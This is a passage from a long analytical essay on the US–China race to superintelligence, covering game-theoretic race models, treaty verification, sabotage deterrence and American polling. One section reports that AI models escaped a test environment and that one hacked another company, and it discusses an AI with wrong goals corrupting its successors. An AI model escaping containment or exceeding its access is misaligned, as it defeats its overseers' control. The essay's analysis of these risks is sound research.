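An attack on the network that controls the weapons would be different, because it might disable all 300 at once. Superintelligence might be very good at finding a flaw that allowed this. But the attacker would have to rely on the flaw still existing on the day of the attack. Some safeguards also don't depend on a network, so an AI couldn't hack them. British submarine commanders, for example, have sealed letters in a safe telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

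Rendall and colleagues warn that the fear of such an attack might make states quicker to fire in a crisis, even if the attack would fail. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength.

A government can credibly threaten nuclear war to prevent an invasion, but hardly to prevent a rival's economy from growing or its companies from taking over a market. If superintelligence brought a country economic dominance, nuclear deterrence would not stop it.

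### What did the nuclear monopoly achieve?

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. They contributed to Japan's surrender and may have discouraged the Soviet Union from attacking Western Europe, though historians disagree about how much. They did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on much of Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948. The United States sent bombers to Britain during the blockade, but it supplied the city by airlift.

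The United States also failed to keep its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy and tested its own bomb in 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given Soviet scientists detailed information about the American design.

To gain a decisive advantage, a country must have both the ability and the political will to stop rivals from developing stronger weapons. The United States had few atomic bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly, and it was unwilling to start another war to keep that monopoly. A country with superintelligence might be more able and more willing to stop its rivals, since it could run as many copies of its AI as it had chips for and might sabotage a rival's data centers without killing anyone. The American monopoly is therefore good evidence that a better weapon doesn't make other countries obey,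 but weaker evidence that the first country with superintelligence would let others catch up.

### Would the leader's economy pull away?

Jeffrey Ding has a broader reason to doubt that being first will matter so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that past industrial revolutions favored the countries where new general-purpose technologies spread most widely, which were not always the ones that led in inventing them. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany excelled in the chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy because, in Ding's account, it trained many ordinary engineers who could put new machinery to use in many industries.

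AI could spread faster than those technologies because it can supply some of the missing skills itself. A factory that switched to electric motors needed engineers to redesign the production line, but a good enough AI could do the redesign itself. A factory adopting AI would still need new equipment and managers willing to change how people work.

In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take a position close to Ding's. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Military power has similar bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues cite skeptics, including Fearon, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

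Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, expect much faster change. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". Tom Davidson, also at Forethought, has argued that one country might then outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. If growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts earlier will pull further and further ahead of one that follows the same path later.

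How far the first country pulls ahead depends on how soon others follow. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world's output starts growing 30 percent a year while everyone else grows 3 percent. After ten years it has 77 percent of the world's output. If everyone else also starts growing 30 percent a year after three years, the leader's share stops rising at 40 percent, and most of the world's output still comes from other countries. To dominate by growth alone, the leader would have to prevent others from automating for much longer, or its growth would have to keep accelerating.

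Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* that AI competition has no single finish line. The current balance of strengths supports him. The United States leads in models and chips, while China has plentiful electricity and a huge manufacturing base, which would help it build robots and weapons once it had good enough AI. Superintelligence could upset this balance, but the American lead in models hasn't yet done so.

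### Would the winner control its AI?

A country could win the race and still lose control to its own AI.

Ord gives several reasons why self-improvement would make this more likely. AI would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. Each model would be a bigger step beyond the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. And a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

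METR's findings support the first of these concerns. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and it is much harder to check whether a model has acceptable goals. When models designed tests of AI systems for METR, its staff found the tests useless. Developers would need AI to do this kind of work well if they wanted safety research to keep up.

Aschenbrenner hoped that a leader with time to spare could use it to make its systems safe. Self-improvement would mean giving up more progress to do so. If AI made research ten times faster, a lab would lose ten months of progress at the old rate for each month it spent checking a model, and a rival six months behind would still need only six months to catch up if the lab paused.

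Developers don't fully control even today's models. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in 2026, and one of Meta's hacked another company. These incidents fall far short of taking power over a country, and METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But Kaplan, one of the people building these systems, wrote that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because it is uncertain whether developers can make its goals match people's.

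### Which premises have gained support since 2024?

The premise that AI speeds up its own development has gained the most support. In 2024 it was a forecast. By late 2026, METR had found that progress at one leading lab was about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Models still fail at open-ended research, so the evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker than the evidence for acceleration.

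Evidence about whether a leader can keep its lead is mixed. Chinese labs have stayed within months of American ones despite four years of export controls, by copying and innovating more than advocates of the controls had hoped. But American labs have far more computing power, and that advantage will matter more if AI does more of the research. The United States therefore has a better chance of a lasting lead than any one American company does.

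There is little new evidence about whether a lead in AI would bring power over other countries. AI has become much better at hacking, which slightly strengthens the case that it would. But nobody has shown that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, and Ding's point that new technology spreads slowly still applies to armies and factories.

The assumption that the winner would control its AI now has less support. Models have escaped from tests and broken into real companies' systems, and they are improving faster at work that computers can check than at the judgment needed to keep them safe. If AI research continues to accelerate, developers will have less time to examine each model before they use it to build the next.

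## Does expecting a single winner make it irrational to slow down?

Many people who fear superintelligence still think it would be too risky for anyone to stop building it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, sums up their view as "We'd like to stop, you see, but we can't." They argue that if we don't build it, a rival will, and that would be worse. On this view, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced.

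Whether it is irrational to slow down depends on how dangerous racing is and how bad it would be to lose. A winner-take-all belief is highly relevant to how bad losing would be but not to how dangerous racing is, so it can't answer the question alone.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can lead AI developers to neglect safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a precaution level, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins. If the winner chose a precaution level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

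A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, a strong form of the winner-take-all belief. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

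If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each sets its level of precaution at μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here e is the enmity between teams, n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Below that maximum, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves the level of precaution.

When μ is 2, the best possible team's lead over the worst possible team is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions. At that value, their formulas give the following risks of disaster.

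| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity never makes the race more dangerous in this model, and usually makes it safer. Adding teams usually increases the risk, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability, an exception that Ding quoted against Anthropic. In that case the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

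In the model, knowing more about capabilities surprisingly makes the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions equal its lead over the runner-up divided by e. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more lets the leader be completely safe. This supports Aschenbrenner's and Anthropic's claim that a comfortable lead is safer than a narrow one.

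This finding doesn't necessarily count against treaties, which depend on countries knowing what their rivals are doing, because an inspector could confirm that a country is obeying a limit without revealing how good its models are. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggested that real teams might use them to escape the equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

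### A race between two countries

A smaller example shows how much the decision to slow down depends on the value of losing. Suppose two countries can each develop AI slowly or fast. For each country, winning is worth 100, disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by the rival is worth L.

- If both go slow, there is a 10 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.
- If only one goes fast, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster, and the fast country wins 90 percent of the remaining cases.
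- If both go fast, there is a 50 percent chance of disaster, and otherwise each is equally likely to win.

When both countries go slow, each can expect 0.9 × (50 + L/2), or 45 + 0.45L. A country that goes fast alone can expect 0.7 × (90 + 0.1L), or 63 + 0.07L. The same method gives the other values.

| Choices | Chance of disaster | Expected value if L = 80 | Expected value if L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
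| Both slow | 10% | 81 each | 45 each |
| One fast | 30% | 69 for the fast country, 57 for the slow one | 63 for the fast country, 7 for the slow one |
| Both fast | 50% | 45 each | 25 each |

If L is 80, a country that loses is still fairly well off, so going slow is better whatever the rival does. If L is 0, losing is as bad as disaster, so going fast is always better. Both countries then go fast and each gets an expected payoff of 25, when each could have had 45 if both had gone slow, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival goes slow, the better choice switches from fast to slow at an L of about 47, where 45 + 0.45L equals 63 + 0.07L. The threshold is the same if the rival goes fast.

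The countries may disagree about L. If only one believes that L is 0, it races alone, and the chance of disaster still rises from 10 to 30 percent. If that belief is wrong and L is really 80 for both, it leaves both countries worse off. The country that races ends up with 69 instead of 81, and its rival ends up with 57 instead of 81.

Some analysts start from assumptions that make it irrational for a country to slow down alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Slowing down alone can then only make the country less secure, because the formula leaves out the risk of disaster.

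### What if racing is more dangerous?

Suppose L is still 0, but the chance of disaster is 60 percent if one country races and 80 percent if both do. If the rival goes slow, going slow is worth 45 and racing is worth 36. If the rival races, going slow is worth 4 and racing is worth 10. Each country now does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. It has two equilibria, one in which both go slow and one in which both race, and both countries prefer the slow one.

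Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma if advocates of the race are right about the military power superintelligence would bring. An AI that could defeat any army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control. To get that far ahead of every rival, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it could dominate their own country as well as others, so an American victory might not preserve American democracy.

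They add that protecting an American project from theft would not make it safe, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't steal the results.

The argument shows that people who believe in a decisive advantage should raise their estimates of the danger, but not that the danger is high enough to make the race something other than a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. In the example with L at 0, a country whose rival goes slow should still race unless racing alone carries more than a 50 percent chance of disaster. Someone who thinks the chance is 20 percent, and that losing would be as bad as disaster, still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

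Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma more gradually in *Against racing to AGI*. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. Then they lower the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3 because it might not gain a decisive advantage, and raise the payoff when neither races from 3 to 5 because cooperation would reduce the risks further.

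They warn readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their ranking. After the first change, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since a lone racer still gets 4 instead of 3. It becomes a trust dilemma only after they add the benefits of cooperation and doubts about the advantage. They could have made a stronger case by also lowering the lone racer's payoff to account for the danger.

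Arguments about safety research support slowing down. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous behavior are also much less useful if a developer can't pause development when a model fails them. Both problems affect even a country that races alone, though it could slow down again if it had a large lead.

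Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put similar ideas into a formal model. Each country chooses whether to race, with a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, or to pause and make its AI completely safe. They let disaster be much worse than losing. Their formulas can be converted to the scale of the example above, where disaster is 0 and winning is 100. For two equally capable countries that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the results are:

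- If losing is worth less than 61, both race.
- If it is worth between 61 and 90, each wants to pause only if the other does.
- If it is worth more than 90, both pause whatever the other does.

These thresholds are higher than 47 partly because racing is less dangerous in this model. The results also change when one country is ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both countries make the same choice, and losing is worth between 57 and 78, the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. This supports the common American worry that China would take advantage of a pause. Pausing in this model means only taking enough care to win safely, so we can learn little from it about a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence.

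Roussel and his co-authors think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They point to warnings from researchers and to the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) at RAND also found that the accumulating risks of AI could create conditions for cooperation. But the belief that losing would be unbearable has also spread since 2023, and it pushes governments away from a moratorium.

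### Are the horses full of soldiers?

Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that people can race even when racing is a mistake. She is responding to the common argument that AI must be a race because AI companies are plainly racing. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so playing chess doesn't help them win anything.

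Her main image is of several cities, each hurrying to pull a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies do the same. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull theirs in is not enough reason for a city to want the biggest one in its own square.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers from a rival's behavior that racing must be worthwhile. The comparison is less exact about the danger, because a horse full of soldiers mostly threatens the city that lets it in, whereas an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone, including a country that holds back. In the original example, the chance of disaster is 30 percent if only the rival races and 50 percent if both do. The value of L determines whether joining is worth that extra danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival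 will, though they doubt anyone could be certain.

### Could verification make a treaty work?

Verification can make a treaty rational even for countries that think losing is as bad as disaster. Suppose L is 0 in the original example and both countries have agreed to go slow. A country can expect 45 if it keeps the agreement. If it cheats, it can expect 63 if nobody notices, but only 25 if its rival finds out in time and speeds up too. Keeping the agreement is therefore the better choice once the chance of timely detection is above about 47 percent.

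In a trust dilemma, a country should go slow if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In the high-risk version of the example, that means thinking there is more than a 40 percent chance. Katzke and Futerman use an example with a wider gap between the outcomes. Both countries get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

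Rivals have nevertheless seldom agreed to limit arms. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who attribute this to a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections that reveal enough to prove a country is complying may also reveal enough to help its enemy. The problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and for those used throughout a country's economy and armed forces.

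Katzke and Futerman expect both problems for AI in general but think superintelligence would be easier to control. A project to build it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see, and no economy would yet depend on it. This argument was more convincing in 2024, when they made it. Labs use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, so satellite images can reveal a data center but not what it is being used for. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

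Even an agreement that works at first may not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, about 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy and needs 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond than its six-month lead suggests.

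But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the model, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. After two years, a cheating follower would need less than six months to reach the leader's level. The countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement from starting.

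The dates depend on assumptions Gan chose for illustration, including how much each country values winning, so they are not forecasts. The mechanism applies more generally. *AI 2040*, the plan by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, calls for a five-year pause, which would require cheap monitoring or some other way to keep the agreement attractive. Limiting the construction of new data centers would address the cause directly. It also remains an equilibrium in Gan's model for both countries to race, so good verification makes a treaty possible but does not ensure that anyone signs it.

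### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that countries deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country could begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers as a last resort. The proposal was notable because Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to compete harder with China.

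The two-country example shows why such a threat might work. Suppose L is 0 and successful sabotage reduces the chance of disaster to 10 percent. Suppose it also cuts the fast country's chance of winning, if there is no disaster, from 90 percent to 10 percent. A country that races alone can expect 63 if sabotage fails and 9 if it succeeds. Racing is no longer worthwhile once sabotage has a one-in-three chance of success.

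The winner-take-all belief makes the threat of sabotage both more credible and more dangerous, because it makes governments willing to run terrible risks. A slow country facing a lone racer can expect only 7 if it does nothing. If sabotage had a one-in-three chance of success, it would be worth attempting even with a 75 percent chance of starting a war as bad as disaster. If L were 80, the same country would accept only about a 15 percent chance of war.

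Critics disagree about whether governments would go that far. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless while superintelligence is still theoretical. But they add that a government might take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

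Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have more practical objections. Attacks on data centers wouldn't stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which would eventually make the largest data centers unnecessary. If AI helped projects defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat might be missiles. Every government would also have to understand that crossing a certain line would invite attack, but progress in AI keeps changing where that line should be. They still think deterrence might gain some time for cooperation, provided it didn't create so much hostility that cooperation became impossible.

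### Can talk of a race start one?

In 2018, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of an actual AI race from the dangers of describing AI development as a race. Describing it that way can help bring a race about, but how easily depends on the strategic situation the competitors face.

In the high-risk trust dilemma, each country goes slow if it thinks there is more than a 40 percent chance that the other will. Suppose both put the chance at 60 percent, so both go slow. Then a speech about winning the race persuades one country that the chance is only 30 percent, and it speeds up. The other notices and speeds up too, and each now has evidence that its rival was racing. The chance of disaster has risen from 10 to 80 percent, although neither country's technology or goals had changed before the speech.

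Talk can also change what people think they would lose. If one country believes that L is 0 and races alone, the chance of disaster in the original example is 30 percent. If it convinces its rival that L is 0, both race and the chance rises to 50 percent. When American officials describe AI as a contest for global dominance, they also tell Chinese officials how bad losing might be.

Advocates of racing usually reply that China will race regardless, in which case such talk makes little difference. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that a race had begun by 2025: governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. Some of this evidence has since weakened, because in 2026 both governments considered restricting foreign access to their best AI.

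Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes essays from a Cambridge University project that go further. The contributors think the race framing gets its power more from being self-fulfilling than from being accurate. This is a reason to choose words carefully, but not to ignore a rival that really is racing. In the original example with L at 0, a country that goes slow while its rival races can expect only 7. Governments also can't negotiate limits on a race they refuse to acknowledge, and they have little reason to pay for inspectors if they think there is nothing to find.

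Silence has mixed effects on the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues note that officials who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to attack a rival to prevent it, but also less likely to prepare for AI that escapes control. Officials who warn about a rival's program can also offer to stop if the rival does. Without that offer, the warning gives the rival another reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman point out that a believable offer is enough to make cooperation the best choice in a trust dilemma.

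### One belief, two policies

Expecting a single winner can make it irrational for a country to slow down alone, but it can still give countries a reason to agree to a treaty. When L is 0 in the original example, both countries race and expect 25, and both would gain from a treaty they could trust.

This remains true even for many people who think losing would be worse than disaster. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. On the example's scale, these officials would give L a negative value. They would still prefer that both countries go slow rather than race, unless L fell below −100, the point at which losing is as far below disaster as winning is above it.

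The belief can lead to a race or a treaty, depending mainly on how dangerous racing is and whether countries can detect cheating in time to respond. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States holds back. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it should build. But if a verified treaty could cut the chance of China building it to 5 percent, the United States should sign. Advocates of racing usually treat the 20 percent as fixed, while advocates of a treaty think American policy can change it.

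## What does the public believe, and would it accept slowing down?

Any government that slows AI development, alone or by treaty, will need voters to tolerate it. American pollsters have asked about both the rivalry with China and the pace of AI, several of them in September 2026, just after leaders of major AI companies had called for a slowdown. Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, and most also think AI is developing too fast. If they have to choose between leading and slowing down, their answer depends a good deal on how the pollster describes the choice.

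### Who do Americans think is ahead?

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 36 percent thought China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced, 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. American models were probably several months ahead at the time, so many respondents were either mistaken or thinking of something other than models, such as robots.

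Americans already leaned toward thinking China was ahead in AI years before DeepSeek made headlines. In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked some Americans to rate their own country's AI research against that of other industrialized countries, and asked others to rate China's. Forty-six percent rated American research above average or best in the world, and 52 percent rated Chinese research that highly.

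Pew also asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Forty-three percent said extremely or very important, 34 percent said somewhat, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all. Among people aged 65 and over, 56 percent said extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

In the spring of 2025, RAND asked 2,000 people to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest) (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). Seventy-two percent gave a score of at least 6, and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND's 72 percent is higher than Pew's 43 percent mainly because the two figures count different answers. Pew's figure rises to 77 percent if it includes people who answered "somewhat important."

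RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI products such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars placed more importance on American leadership in AI, but were hardly more worried about China taking the lead. RAND concluded that many Americans want to lead because they see AI as an opportunity, and that their worry about China comes from the wider rivalry between the two countries. This is plausible, but using ChatGPT doesn't teach people the arguments about decisive advantage, so those who had read *Situational Awareness* might have answered differently.

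People give less importance to leading in AI when pollsters list it among other goals. AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults in late September 2026 what the government should prioritize in AI. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, but slightly fewer than half said it about competing with China.

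### Do people want AI to slow down?

In the same AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. These answers don't show what people want done, since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still believe that nobody can or should stop it.

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked more directly what American AI companies should do, and offered four answers. Forty-seven percent of respondents wanted the companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. That month, a poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

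This preference predates the September appeals by company leaders. In polls from 2024 or earlier by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, 82 percent of Americans preferred to slow development and 8 percent to speed it up. An advocacy group's polls deserve some suspicion, but the university and media polls of 2026 show the same preference.

Most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll also wanted new rules for AI and thought Donald Trump's administration and Congress were not taking its risks seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

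The share who fear that AI could destroy humanity varies with the wording:

- In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival.
- In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17 percent who were almost certain that it would or could.
- In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent thought human extinction because of AI was likely, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

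These figures are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20 percent could reasonably be concerned, call the risk moderate, and say that extinction is not likely.

Few of these people vote on the issue. Jain reports that only 6 percent of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely and still left AI off their list. That survey ended in early June, and the events of September may have made AI more important to voters. But if many still care this little, politicians could either ignore majority support for a slowdown or accept a slowdown without losing many votes.

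### What happens when the question mentions China?

The best comparison comes from the Politico poll of September 13–15, in which the London firm Public First gave the same people a version of the choice both with and without foreign competition.

When one question set the risks of AI against its benefits, 48 percent said that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent wanted them to continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Respondents were split on another question, which asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries in order to reduce the danger (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). The mention of other countries was probably part of the reason the 17-point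 lead for caution disappeared, but the two questions also offered different alternatives, which may also have contributed.

Other polls have found that voters still favor caution when asked about competition with China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if this potentially meant giving up the American lead to China. In March 2025, the firm had also found that most voters wanted stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that survey also wanted to keep America's lead and slow down China's AI development.

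| Poll | What respondents had to accept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Putting safety above staying at the forefront of AI innovation | 81% safety, 14% innovation |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, giving up benefits of advanced AI | 48% pause, 31% continue |
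| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules, potentially giving China the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | A slowdown, potentially falling behind | Split |

The Quinnipiac figure of 81 percent comes from International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

Support seems to depend partly on whether the question is about safety rules or slowing down. People know safety standards from cars and medicines, and many probably expect companies to meet them without losing much time. But a slowdown means having less advanced AI than would otherwise be available. This would help explain why Change Research found a majority for caution and Politico did not, although both polls mentioned falling behind. The polls also differed in timing and sample, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

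Pollsters have also described losing the lead only as a possibility. Swartz's title refers to falling behind China, but Change Research asked about "potentially" ceding the lead, so a voter could choose strict rules while thinking that the United States would probably stay ahead. A question that said China *would* take the lead, perhaps permanently, would be a harder test, but a less realistic one, since nobody knows whether this would happen.

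Pew's finding that only 12 percent of Americans think their country is ahead makes poll questions about giving up the lead harder to interpret. Many Americans may feel they have no lead to lose. Others may think a country already behind can't risk slowing down. Pollsters could separate these groups by first asking respondents who they think is ahead.

The most important omission is what China would do. Quinnipiac asked about companies in the United States, and a respondent who wanted them to slow down may have pictured Chinese companies slowing down too, or may not have thought about them. Change Research and Politico described a drawback that would arise mainly if the United States acted alone. None of these questions describes a slowdown that both countries accept and can verify. Support for such an agreement could well be higher than support for a slowdown by the United States alone, but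 these polls didn't measure it.

### How much do the parties differ?

Democrats and Republicans are closer on the dangers of AI than on the importance of leading it.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| Developers should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
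| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew) | 34% | 54% |

The Politico rows compare people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who voted for Donald Trump. The AP-NORC figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that Trump voters were almost evenly divided about a pause, with 44 percent for it and 40 percent for continuing. Harris voters favored it by 58 percent to 28. Trump voters were also more likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries, so mentioning competition probably reduces support for a slowdown more among Republicans than among Democrats.

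But when Change Research offered Republicans the trade-off, more of them wanted regulation than opposed it, even if it might mean losing the lead. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, compared with 80 percent of Democrats. The summary doesn't name the pollster, so this survey deserves less weight than the others. Safety is also easy to choose when the question doesn't say what people would have to give up for it.

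Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China was ahead, by 43 percent to 30, but much less likely to think American leadership was very important. So people who think their country is behind don't necessarily care more about catching up. Young adults also attach less importance to American leadership than older adults do, and in the AP-NORC poll they were more worried about AI's speed than people over 60.

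Party leaders might still change these opinions. Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit, and voters often adopt the views of politicians they support. In the mid-September survey, 40 percent of Republicans approved of his AI policy, 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent weren't sure. That leaves a large group he could persuade. He would have more trouble persuading the country as a whole, since 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI.

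Ortutay and Sanders spoke to Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who considers herself a moderate. She couldn't see why competition should prevent Americans from being more humane about AI, and she disliked the reasoning "they're doing it, so we have to do it". She rejected the main argument for the race without disputing that China is racing.

### Can a message change people's minds?

Polls show that people who want to lead tend to be less keen on slowing down, but they can't show that one attitude causes the other. Experiments are better for testing cause and effect because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads.

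Zhang and Dafoe ran such an experiment on attitudes toward an AI arms race. They told all respondents that leading analysts believed one was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and cyberattacks. Some respondents read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- A nationalist article argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
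- An article about the risks of an arms race warned that it could make a catastrophic war more likely, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article about common humanity gave the same warning about war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research or common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

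On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one was almost no help in predicting their view on the other. Many Americans evidently saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Similarly, Change Research found in 2025 that most voters wanted both strict rules and an American lead.

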